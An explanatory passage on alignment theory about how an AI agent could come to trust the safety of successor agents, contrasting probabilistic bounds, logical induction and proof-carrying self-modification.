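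A method that uses probability also needs something to decrease. A commenter on Payor's post proposed that an agent accept a successor if it can prove that the successor will probably be safe, with a permitted chance of failure for each generation. If every generation may fail with a chance of 1 percent, a line of 100 could have only about a 37 percent chance of staying safe throughout, and a line of 500 less than 1 percent. If the permitted chance starts at 1 percent and halves each generation, the total risk stays below 2 percent however long the line gets, but each agent has to be surer of its successor than its parent was of it.

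Payor answered that real agents may well need probabilities, but that whatever works with probabilities can probably also work in logic once researchers find the missing pieces. He also asked why we should trust the probabilities on questions of safety. The best method he knew, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It comes to trust its future self in the limit, but it may be wrong for any finite period.

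A reply in the discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggests that an AI would need probabilities to judge whether another machine's hardware works and whether the machine runs the code it appears to run, but would probably still use deductive logic to reason about what that code does. Work on deductive reasoning about code continues outside the tiling literature. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues that self-modifying programs should have to supply a proof with each modification, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting.
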